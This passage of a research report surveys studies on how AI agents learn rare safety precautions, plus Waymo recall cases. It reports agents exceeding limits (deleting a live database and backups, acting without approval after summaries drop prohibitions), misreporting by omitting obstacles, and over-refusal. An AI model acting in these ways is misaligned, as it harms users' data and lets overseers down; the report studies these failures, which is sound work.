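| Router with experts trained on unsafe answers | 800 | 74% to 94% |

Much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the router design, which reached 73% without training on any unsafe answers. Training the experts on unsafe answers raised the average by about another ten points. GPT-4 wrote the 800 safe answers, but it refused outright about 75% of the time, so the researchers retried until they got an informative answer. At that rate, 800 usable answers take about 3,200 attempts.

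Surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning on 800 safe answers did little here, though Bianchi et al. saw a large improvement with 500. This is probably because most of Bianchi et al.'s examples were refusals, and "refuse if the request is malicious" is a simple rule. Hashemzadeh et al. wanted answers that gave useful information but left out the dangerous parts, which requires a different decision for each request. They also trained without the 20,000 general examples that Bianchi et al. used. If the difference in difficulty is the main reason, a precaution that takes judgement will need more examples than one that only requires the agent to stop.

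The routers did apply what they learned to new dangers. When the model had safe answers and experts for only four categories, it responded safely to 76% to 96% of prompts in the other categories. As in the missing-mass example with 100 kinds of warning, a learner that treats many dangers as one kind needs examples of only some of them.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Adding routine examples to a training set lowers the share of safety examples but not their number. This does no harm in the description-length calculation, but it may in actual training. A network adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, and Bianchi and colleagues used batches of 128. When they had 100 safety examples among 20,100, about half of the batches contained only general examples. Their results do not separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number, because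 the share rose from 0.5% to 9.1% as the number increased.

Li, Yu and colleagues varied share and number more independently when they looked for the best mixture of safety examples and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Four of their mixtures are especially useful for comparing the two.

| Safety examples | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Share of safety examples | Unsafe answers |
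|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 63% | 1.90% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 42% | 1.50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.55% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 50% | 1.05% |

With 1,000 safety examples, reducing their share from 63% to 42% did not make the model less safe. With the share fixed at 50%, raising the number of safety examples from 1,000 to 1,400 reduced unsafe answers by about a third. Both comparisons suggest that the number of safety examples matters more than their share. But a model trained on the 1,000 safety examples alone gave only 1.00% unsafe answers, so adding the first 600 harmless requests did increase unsafe answers.

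The evidence is weak for precautions needed only once in a hundred cases. The reduction by a third was a difference of only ten answers out of 2,000, which could be chance. Safety examples always made up at least 42% of the total, and the added examples weren't routine, since they taught the model to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. A better test would mix the same 13 safety examples with 1,000 routine ones in one run and 20,000 in another.

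Research on memorisation gives another reason to expect the number of examples to matter. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a learner may have to memorise examples it has seen only once to come close to the best possible accuracy. A single example can then be valuable even if it is a tiny share of the data, but it helps only with new cases that resemble it.

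### Reasons in place of examples

An example refusal shows a model what to do but not why. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding the reason helps in *Think Before Refusal*. They fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the training set, each refusal followed a written explanation of the danger.

The explanations greatly reduced over-refusal. After training without explanations, Llama-2-70B answered 64% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 96% after training with GPT-4's explanations. Either way, it complied with at most 1% of harmful requests. The models' own explanations helped less and could slightly reduce safety. With its own explanations, Gemma-2-9B complied with 10% of the malicious instructions in one test, compared with 7% without explanations and 3% with GPT-4's.

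All 200 of Si and colleagues' safety examples ended in a refusal, so the models learned to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous without seeing any examples of them. Li, Yu and colleagues used 1,200 examples of such questions for the same purpose. Explanations can therefore replace some examples, at least those that show when a precaution is unnecessary. It is less clear whether they can replace examples of the danger itself, because Si and colleagues used the same 200 harmful requests with and without explanations.

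OpenAI's deliberative alignment also uses written rules. It trains a model on the text of a safety policy and teaches it to reason about that policy before answering. According to Si and colleagues, Guan and colleagues found in 2024 that this made models harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Written reasons could be especially useful for standing precautions. One sentence can explain that a failed change would destroy the database, which demonstrations of backups don't show, however many there are. A written rule can also describe a danger that has not happened yet, but only if somebody has thought of it. Models often fail to act on such a rule, though, even when they recognise the danger.

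### What data selection leaves out

Some common ways of selecting examples for small training sets can leave out rare cases. When Zhou and colleagues collected answers from Stack Exchange for LIMA, they removed those under 1,200 characters and those written in the first person, to keep the style of a helpful assistant. A short reply such as "I would make a copy first" would be removed for both reasons. Other developers have a language model score each example and keep the best. The model usually scores each example separately, so the only example of a particular danger gets no extra credit.

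Li, Yu and colleagues designed their selection method to cover rare dangers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to topics such as biological weapons. They looked for features more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones, then repeatedly chose the request that added the most new features per word. Their 1,200 chosen examples covered 91.7% of these features, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size.

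The researchers also compared selection methods by training models on 1,200 examples from another dataset. In one test with disguised requests, the model trained on randomly selected examples gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time. Clustering, which groups similar requests and picks a typical one from each group, reduced this only to 17.8%. The researchers' own method reduced it to 10.0%, so selecting examples for coverage can make a model trained on a small set safer than selecting them at random.

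The results depended on how the researchers counted new features. When they counted them per request instead of per word, the method favoured long requests, which tend to have more features. The resulting model was safer than one trained on random examples when requests were disguised, but less safe when they were plain. In one test, 5.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random examples. The method also treats every feature as equally important, however much harm is at stake, and it cannot cover dangers missing from the larger dataset.

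### Refusing a request and taking care within a task

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses a harmful request. The database agent receives a legitimate request, and refusing it would not help the company. The agent has to do the job and also take a precaution, such as making a backup or asking about an unclear instruction. Training on refusals may not teach it to take that precaution, because the request contains nothing malicious to recognise.

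*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests more directly how carefully agents carry out tasks. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. One language model acts as the agent, another simulates the results of its actions, and a third scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

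All 19 open-weight models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers had trained at least some of them for safety, but their average safety scores ranged from only 0.9 to 1.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 2.3 and 2.6, depending on which model did the scoring. Safety training for chat therefore does not reliably make a model careful with tools.

Plaut then trained four of the models on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, teaching them to prefer the safer attempt. After this training, the model that had guessed the dose asked the user for it instead. The two safety datasets contained about 11,000 and 13,000 pairs, but each training run used only the pairs from 72 tasks, and Plaut tested the models on the other 72. Many comparisons from fairly few tasks were enough to teach a precaution that carried over to new tasks.

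These tasks are much closer to the database example than harmful requests are, but danger is common in them because each task includes a risk and the simulation makes trouble more likely. The experiment shows that models can learn to take care when nearly all their training concerns it. It does not show whether they would learn the same from one risky task among 100 routine ones.

### Whether training for usefulness erases caution

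A model that has learned a precaution may lose it when developers train it further on ordinary work. Studies of chat models have repeatedly found such losses, even when the new data are harmless. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on harmless, specialised datasets. After training on medical questions and answers, the share of harmful questions that Llama-3 answered unsafely rose from 4.4% to 15.3%, and Mistral's share rose from 16.0% to 41.2%.

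The loss depended partly on the form of the answers. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the medical answers as clear lists without changing their meaning, Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers stayed at 4.5%, but Mistral's still rose to 37.7%. Another harmless dataset, about Singaporean culture, caused little or no loss in two of the three models. Many of its answers contained phrases such as "as an AI", which may have reinforced the role the models learned in safety training.

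Developers often filter training data with reward models, programs that score answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Li, Chen and colleagues found that five such programs often gave lower scores to the rewritten answers, even though they helped keep the trained models safe. Choosing the higher-scoring version could therefore make the trained model less safe.

Plaut expected his agents to lose their caution in the same way. After training them for safety, he trained them again to prefer the more helpful of two attempts, whether or not it was safe. To measure how much of the safety training survived, he calculated

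(S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful)

where S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_safe is the score after safety training alone, and S_helpful is the score after helpfulness training alone. A value of 0 means that the second round of training erased the safety gains, and a value of 1 means that it left them intact. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gains persisted. For individual models and settings it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

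Several differences could explain why the agents kept more of their caution than the chat models did. The medical data contained no harmful requests, so the chat models got no further practice at refusing them. Plaut's agents, by contrast, trained on the same kind of risky task in both rounds. Some attempts in his data were also both safe and helpful, and Plaut suggests that this overlap may have protected the safety gains. A database agent that goes through thousands more routine jobs without a warning more closely resembles the chat models, so the 84% may be too optimistic for it.

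Plaut also could not rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much. When he reversed the order, the later safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness, leaving only 4% to 11% on average. Across all his training runs, safer models were generally less helpful. Some attempts in the training data scored well on both safety and helpfulness, often because the agent had looked up the missing information before acting. None of the trained models learned to do this consistently, even when Plaut rewarded both together, though he had fewer training pairs for that version.

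## Experiments with language models that learn from their own experience

A language model can change its behaviour without retraining. Developers can put the results of its earlier choices into its prompt, or let it save notes after each job and read some of them before the next. Unlike fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so whatever it learns has to be in the text it reads. Learning this way can take very little data, because one sentence about a lost database may be enough. But the text has to include the rare case, and the model has to weigh that case correctly.

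### Following the latest result

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave language models the kind of repeated choices that psychologists give to people. They used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and recruited 110 people for comparison. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times and saw the outcomes of both after every choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise.

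Choosing the safe option resembles taking a standing precaution. It gives up 1 point each time and prevents a drop of 11 points, from +1 to −10, in 10% of rounds. The precaution is just worth taking, because the break-even rate is 1/11, or 9.1%, slightly below 10%. A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 point but won 10 points 10% of the time, which made it slightly better than the safe option.

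| | Took the gamble with a rare large loss | Took the gamble with a rare large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history in every prompt | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, history only in the earlier chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, full history in every prompt | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, history only in the earlier chat | 82% | 49% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

Both models neglected the rare loss at least as much as people did, and in most cases they improved little over 100 rounds of practice. The mistake was small, since the gamble lost only 0.1 points per round on average.

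The researchers attribute the models' choices to reliance on the latest result. An agent that always picks the option that paid more in the previous round will take the first gamble after every win, or in 90% of rounds, and avoid it for one round after each large loss. Across four tasks, the models' choices matched this rule 78% to 91% of the time on average, compared with 67% for people. The models rarely gambled right after a large loss, but one round later they had almost returned to their usual rate. People instead showed the delayed, wavy response that Erev describes.

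In the task with the rare gain, the rule matched only 56% of GPT-4o mini's choices when the history was in the earlier chat. A different rule, which stays with an option only while it pays more than zero, matched 92%. Usually neither option paid more than zero, so the model switched back and forth and gambled about half the time.

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the habit comes from training models to predict the next word, since recent text usually matters most for that, but they did not test this explanation. In half of the conditions, every prompt included the full list of results, and the models still failed to compare the two averages. More data will not help a learner like this. If the database agent followed only the latest result, it would make a backup only right after a failed change, so it would skip the backup before 99% of changes however long its log was.

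### Histories in place of stated odds

Later models can do much better with a list of past results. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between two options. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, then asked for a single choice. They call the difference in behaviour between the two formats the description-history gap, after the description-experience gap in people.

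The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems such as mathematics, usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Replacing the stated odds with histories changed the choices of these three reasoning models only moderately, and those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 least. The conversational models' choices changed greatly and moved further from the maximiser's.

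Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed a great deal when they saw histories, so training for reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent this. Many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which suggests they used more than the last few lines.

None of the gambles involved a rare event, however. One pair offered a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, another an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the last a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. Each pair also had a version with losses. The lowest probability was 10%, and an event that likely is absent from only 12% of histories of 20 payoffs. The experiment shows that some models can estimate ordinary odds from a list, but it doesn't show whether they would take precautions after seeing a single disaster in a list of 100 outcomes.

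The two experiments differ in their tasks as well as in the age of their models. Ge and colleagues asked for one choice from a finished list, while Horowitz and Plonsky asked for 100 choices in a row. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) used a task closer to the work an agent does. Models accepted or declined nine contracts in turn, earning or losing $1 on each one they accepted, with all their earlier results in the prompt. But each contract had about an even chance of success, so this experiment did not test rare failures either.

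### Notes from harmless work

Many agents keep notes instead of a full list of results. After each task, a program condenses the record into a short piece of advice, and before a new task it retrieves the notes that seem most relevant. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes affect safety when they come only from harmless tasks. They let agents built on seven models collect notes while browsing websites or doing simulated housework. Then they gave the agents harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge how many the agents carried out.

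In one version, the agents used a fixed set of notes, and the share of harmful requests they carried out rose for all seven models on all three tests. In another version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. Here the researchers tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the change by removing the notes and expanding the general instructions to the same length. The table gives the results for harmful requests in a web browser.

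| Model | Without notes | With notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore mattered, not the length of the prompt. To find out how, Zhao and colleagues read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In half of the cases with GPT-4o in the browser, the note gave a general procedure for getting things done. In 45%, it described an action that was harmless in its original task but dangerous in the new one. An example from the household tasks is lighting a flame. In the other 5%, the note only showed the agent the correct output format, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed.

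In the household test, the format explained 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the agents had gained skill rather than lost caution, so the overall increase somewhat overstates the loss. But most of the cases fit the researchers' explanation that notes about finished jobs describe how to proceed and seldom when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless.

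Adding notes about refused requests largely prevented the decline in safety. It also made the agents fail more often at harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. Models fine-tuned on many refusals have the same problem.

These tests measure refusals, so they bear only indirectly on rare precautions, but the database agent's notes would probably have the same bias. If the agent had stopped at a warning in 1% of its past jobs and retrieved three notes at random, there would be a 97% chance that none described stopping. Retrieval by relevance could do better if the program matched notes on the warning, but matching them on the type of database would return three routine jobs.

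The decline may also come without warning. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an experiment in which an agent's safety stayed stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. Developers who tested that agent after 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong.

### Learning from one-bit warnings

An agent's record can also include explicit signs of danger. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) let agents write their own safety rules from such signs. The agent made several attempts at a task, then read its actions, its rewards and a one-bit warning for each dangerous step. The warning included no reason and no indication of how much harm the step had done. The agent then rewrote its own instructions, and only those carried over to the next round. A score hidden from the agent measured what the designer really wanted.

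Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five grid puzzles and five text scenarios. One scenario was a database migration much like the running example. The agent could change the database's structure step by step or replace it all at once. Replacing it earned 2 extra points of visible reward but destroyed data, which took 10 points off the hidden score. By the final round, agents that received warnings always changed the structure step by step. Agents that saw only the reward replaced it all at once in every attempt.

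Most agents with warnings found safe behaviour within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 attempts. Their rules could be precise. In a puzzle where pushing a box into a corner was irreversible, an agent wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous but from the west was safe. Agents given a single warning for a whole attempt, without the step that caused it, eventually did as well but sometimes took a round longer.

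Reflecting on reward alone could make an agent worse. In a boat race on a small track, Claude started with the best policy, going clockwise, which had a hidden score of 20. Its hidden score fell to 0 after one round of reflection and to −10 after two, which was the score of the worst policy considered. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent became less safe without gaining reward. Two of the three runs ended with a hidden score near −10, while the third kept the best policy.

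The comparison is flawed, however, because agents without access to warnings read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even when they had done something dangerous. They received false reassurance as well as a misleading reward, and an agent told nothing about safety might have been more careful.

The warnings worked quickly partly because the dangers were common. If a danger arose in 1% of jobs, there would be only a 14% chance of encountering it in 15 attempts. But an agent need not encounter a rare danger to learn a standing precaution against it. A monitor could warn the agent each time it skipped a backup, much like giving it small, frequent penalties. Somebody would have to know that skipping backups is dangerous, but Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous action is easier than writing a complete rule in advance.

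Real monitors also make mistakes. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, the average hidden score in the grid puzzles fell to 85% of its level with accurate warnings. In the worst puzzle it fell to 41%. Gallego did not test monitors that miss dangers but expects them to do more damage, because an agent can notice that false warnings are inconsistent, while a missed danger does not appear in its record at all.

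### How often a rare pattern has to recur

When no monitor labels the danger, an agent has to find the pattern in its own history. Su (2026) measured how much history this takes in *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents*. The learner was a small network that took a simulated robot's sensor signals as input and selected issues for a language model to think about. In the rare pattern, the signals looked normal for a long time and then changed abruptly. Su scored the network from 0 to 1, based on what share of the necessary issues it selected and what share of its selections were necessary.

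| Past situations in training | Score on the rare pattern |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.777 |
| 250 | 0.912 |
| 500 | 0.996 |
| 2,000 | 0.998 |
| 8,000 | 0.999 |

The neglect was greater with less data, as one would expect if scarce data caused it. But Su does not say how common the pattern was, so it is unclear how many examples of it the network had seen. If the pattern occurred in 1% of situations, a set of 100 might well contain no examples. Even then, the network might still score well above zero by raising issues, such as looking for a cause, that it had learned from other abnormal situations.

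Another of Su's experiments tested how many times a rule had to occur before a system could find it. The rules were hidden in long records of meaningless event codes, and in each rule one event, followed much later by a second, eventually led to a third. A program ranked candidate rules by the evidence for them, and a language model decided which to accept. With one or two occurrences of each rule, the system found none. With four, its average score was 0.33 and varied widely between runs, and with eight it found every rule in all five runs. A warning that appears in 1% of jobs would take an average of 800 jobs to appear eight times.

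The threshold partly reflects how much evidence the program required before it proposed a rule. Finding the rules did not require the language model, since ranking them by statistics alone worked equally well. The meaningless codes also prevented the model from using what it already knew, whereas an agent that can read the words "this will delete all records" should not need eight examples.

### Lessons from bad luck

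A model that writes a lesson after every job can also learn too much from one event. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools for a routine task such as sending invoices. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. Each model first read about a previous run, whose result Nakayashiki had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. In a new session, the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

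After the better tool had failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson they had written from that failure, but in only 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson added no evidence beyond the log and the previous result. One more failure should hardly matter. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.7%.

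Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The lessons therefore exaggerated failures but not lucky successes, much like the hot stove effect. This is mildly reassuring for precautions, because an agent that skips a backup and loses nothing has had a lucky success. But these models also had a long, reliable log to check the lesson against, which an agent that keeps only its lessons would lack.

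An agent that overreacts to failure can also come to neglect a precaution if the precaution itself fails. If its first backup happens to hang, for example, the agent could write a note such as "skip the backup if time is short" and follow it for hundreds of jobs.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39% of cases with its own lesson. The effect was about 4 percentage points instead of 18 when the log included a note that failures were independent. Without that note, switching was less clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could mean that the tool was currently broken.

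Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, asking the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time, and the rate of switching fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the same instruction was used after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Neither change worked for every model.

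### When a summary drops a prohibition

An agent can also lose an instruction to take a precaution. Long jobs produce more text than a model can use at once, so the software running the model replaces the earlier text with a summary. The summary usually covers the goal, the work done and the work left. It can easily omit an instruction such as "do not deploy without approval", because an agent that has obeyed the instruction so far has nothing to report about it.

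Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, measured what happens after such an omission. Five models worked on legitimate tasks in a simulated environment that always offered a safe way to proceed. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether a summary had dropped the prohibitions, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. They tested all eight combinations in six kinds of work, with 1,200 runs in total. A run counted as a violation only if the agent carried out a forbidden action that changed the environment.

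| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions still in the text | 0% | 9% |
| Summary without the prohibitions | 0% | 55% |

Ying and colleagues emphasise that neither a missing prohibition nor an available forbidden action did much harm alone. This is partly true by definition, since no agent can carry out an impossible action. It is more informative that, when the forbidden action was possible, the violation rate was 9% with the prohibitions and 55% without them. Neither time pressure nor the presence of a dangerous tool can explain that difference, because the design varied each factor while holding the other two fixed. Time pressure had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% on average when the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden action was possible, though one model violated the rules slightly less often under pressure.

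The summary in these runs had also shortened the text, which might have confused the models. The researchers therefore compared three versions of the text in four kinds of work where violations had been common. None of 100 runs with the full text ended in a violation, and neither did any run with a summary that kept the prohibitions. When the summary left the prohibitions out, 87% of runs ended in a violation.

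The result also held for ten new kinds of work. Under time pressure and with the forbidden action available, agents without the prohibitions committed violations in 62% of 250 runs, while agents with the prohibitions committed none in 250 runs. A true rate of about 1% could still produce no violations in 250 runs, so the experiment cannot rule out rare lapses.

Even without the prohibitions, agents behaved safely in 38% of the runs, so they had some general caution, though how often they did so depended on the task. When asked to prepare for restoring an earlier version of a live system, every agent restored it without approval, no longer knowing that approval was required. Only 20% of runs ended in a violation when the forbidden action was giving someone privileged access.

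The researchers removed the prohibitions deliberately, so these rates do not show how often real summaries omit them. The risk is probably greater for triggered precautions than for standing ones. An agent that backs up the database before every change leaves backups throughout its record, and a summary of its work is likely to mention them. An instruction to stop at a warning leaves no such trace until a warning appears. Ying and colleagues recommend that developers keep permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions separate from the history, so that they remain when the software shortens the history.

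## Observation and testing of systems in use

When a system in use leaves out a precaution, the cause is usually unclear from the incident alone. Companies seldom publish their training data, and a missing precaution looks the same whatever caused it. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because companies in the US have to explain safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

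### School buses and a software update

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, since children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo began driving past such buses. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars recognised the buses and slowed or stopped, but then set off again while the lights were still flashing. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then treated their stop as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

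Stopping for the bus is a triggered precaution, and the cars had detected the trigger. A general lack of data is an unlikely cause, because the fault appeared only with the new release, when Waymo had more driving experience than ever. The new prediction method may have learned from too few encounters with stopped buses, but nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests this. The immediate cause was that two rules conflicted and the cars followed the wrong one.

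Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated every affected car to prioritize staying stopped. Austin's school district then complained in a letter to NHTSA that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo had assured it of a fix. Some of those cars may not have been updated yet, but that cannot explain the later violations. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

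One of the January cases had a different cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car drove past the bus after a remote human assistant answered "No" to a question from the car. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet reported that human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of such violations in Austin. But human drivers also far outnumber self-driving cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met.

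In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) noted that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

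### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of them passed signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

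That "and/or" leaves the cause unclear. A car that fails to recognise a closure may need more examples of closures. If it recognises the closure but gives it too little priority, it needs a different objective or rule, and more examples of the same kind may not help. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also added better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. Because Waymo made so many changes at once, even a complete success would not have shown which cause had mattered.

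Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported 11 more incidents in closed lanes after the update, between October 1 and November 9. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but did not yet have a software fix.

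Keeping the cars off freeways replaces a precaution they take only at closures with one that always applies. It makes many trips slower, but it works even if the cars cannot recognise a closure.

Two other recalls involved cars that had noticed the sign of danger. In one, a car could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the other, in which a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer. To obey an officer, a car sometimes has to remember a signal it can no longer see.

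A shortage of examples could still have contributed to the freeway incidents. Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California only in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving, and it says its freeway miles are still too limited for a separate comparison with human drivers. A company can have a lot of data overall but very little on unusual lane closures. To find out whether a shortage contributed, investigators would need to know how many closures the training data contained and how closely they resembled the ones the cars entered.

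### What the average leaves out

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Independent researchers at IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, found a similar advantage. Their *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

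Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not measure how the cars behave on freeways. A crash rate would also have missed the 11 incidents in the autumn, because none led to a collision.

Even if these lapses had caused crashes, the average would hardly have changed. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. If each of the 13 cars that entered construction zones in April and May had injured someone, and the comparison had included those crashes, the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. If those injuries had all been serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have fallen much further, from 95% to 72%, because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Counting only severe outcomes therefore makes a neglected precaution easier to detect, although estimating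 their rate takes many more miles.

Software updates make the average harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). One release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault after the cars had driven many millions of miles without it.

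### Deleted databases and unreported obstacles

Software agents have no comparable recall reports, so the causes of their failures are harder to trace. When Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the user had already told it not to change the running system, so it did not have to infer this code freeze from examples. It may have seen few freezes in training, but only its developers could check. Replit then announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching real data. This separation prevents the harm whether the agent lacked examples, forgot the instruction or ignored it, so its success would not show which of these caused the deletion.

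In the PocketOS case, the database already had backups as a precaution, but nothing kept the coding agent from deleting them along with the database. More demonstrations might have made the agent more careful, but a backup it had no permission to delete would have survived even a careless agent.

A less dramatic precaution is to tell the user when something has blocked the work. This takes one sentence and keeps the user from relying on an unfinished job. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Since the models could report obstacles when told to, the omissions are more likely to come from a habit of presenting work as complete than from a lack of relevant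 examples. Training that rewards jobs that look finished could produce that habit, but the test results do not show that it did.

### Scoring precautions separately from the task

Developers can look for these omissions before an incident, but they will not find them with a test that scores only the finished job. Lu and colleagues (2025) built *IS-Bench* to check precautions in simulated household tasks, with 161 scenarios and 388 safety risks. For each risk, a program checks whether the agent took the right step at the right moment, since some precautions must come before a dangerous action and others after it. An agent that cooks a meal and leaves the stove on has completed the task but failed the safety check. Leading models at the time often missed such steps. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they also completed fewer tasks as a result.

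*ST-WebAgentBench*, by Levy and colleagues, applies the same idea to office software. Each task comes with rules, such as asking for the user's consent before an irreversible action, and the agent gets credit only if it finishes the task without breaking any of them. Across three agents, the average score was less than two-thirds of the completion rate when rule violations were ignored.

These tests are from an earlier generation of models, but the gap has not closed, as the 2026 tests by Shang and colleagues showed.

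Such benchmarks cannot show how an agent behaves when risks are rare. *IS-Bench* has more than two risks per scenario on average, while an agent in use may complete a hundred routine jobs before it encounters a risk. The agent's developers may also have trained it on similar tests. To measure neglect in ordinary work, developers would have to hide a few dangerous jobs among many routine ones and score the dangerous jobs separately.

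### How many clean tests are enough

A developer who finds no failures in a test still has to work out how high the failure rate could be. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, as with any event missing from a sample. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

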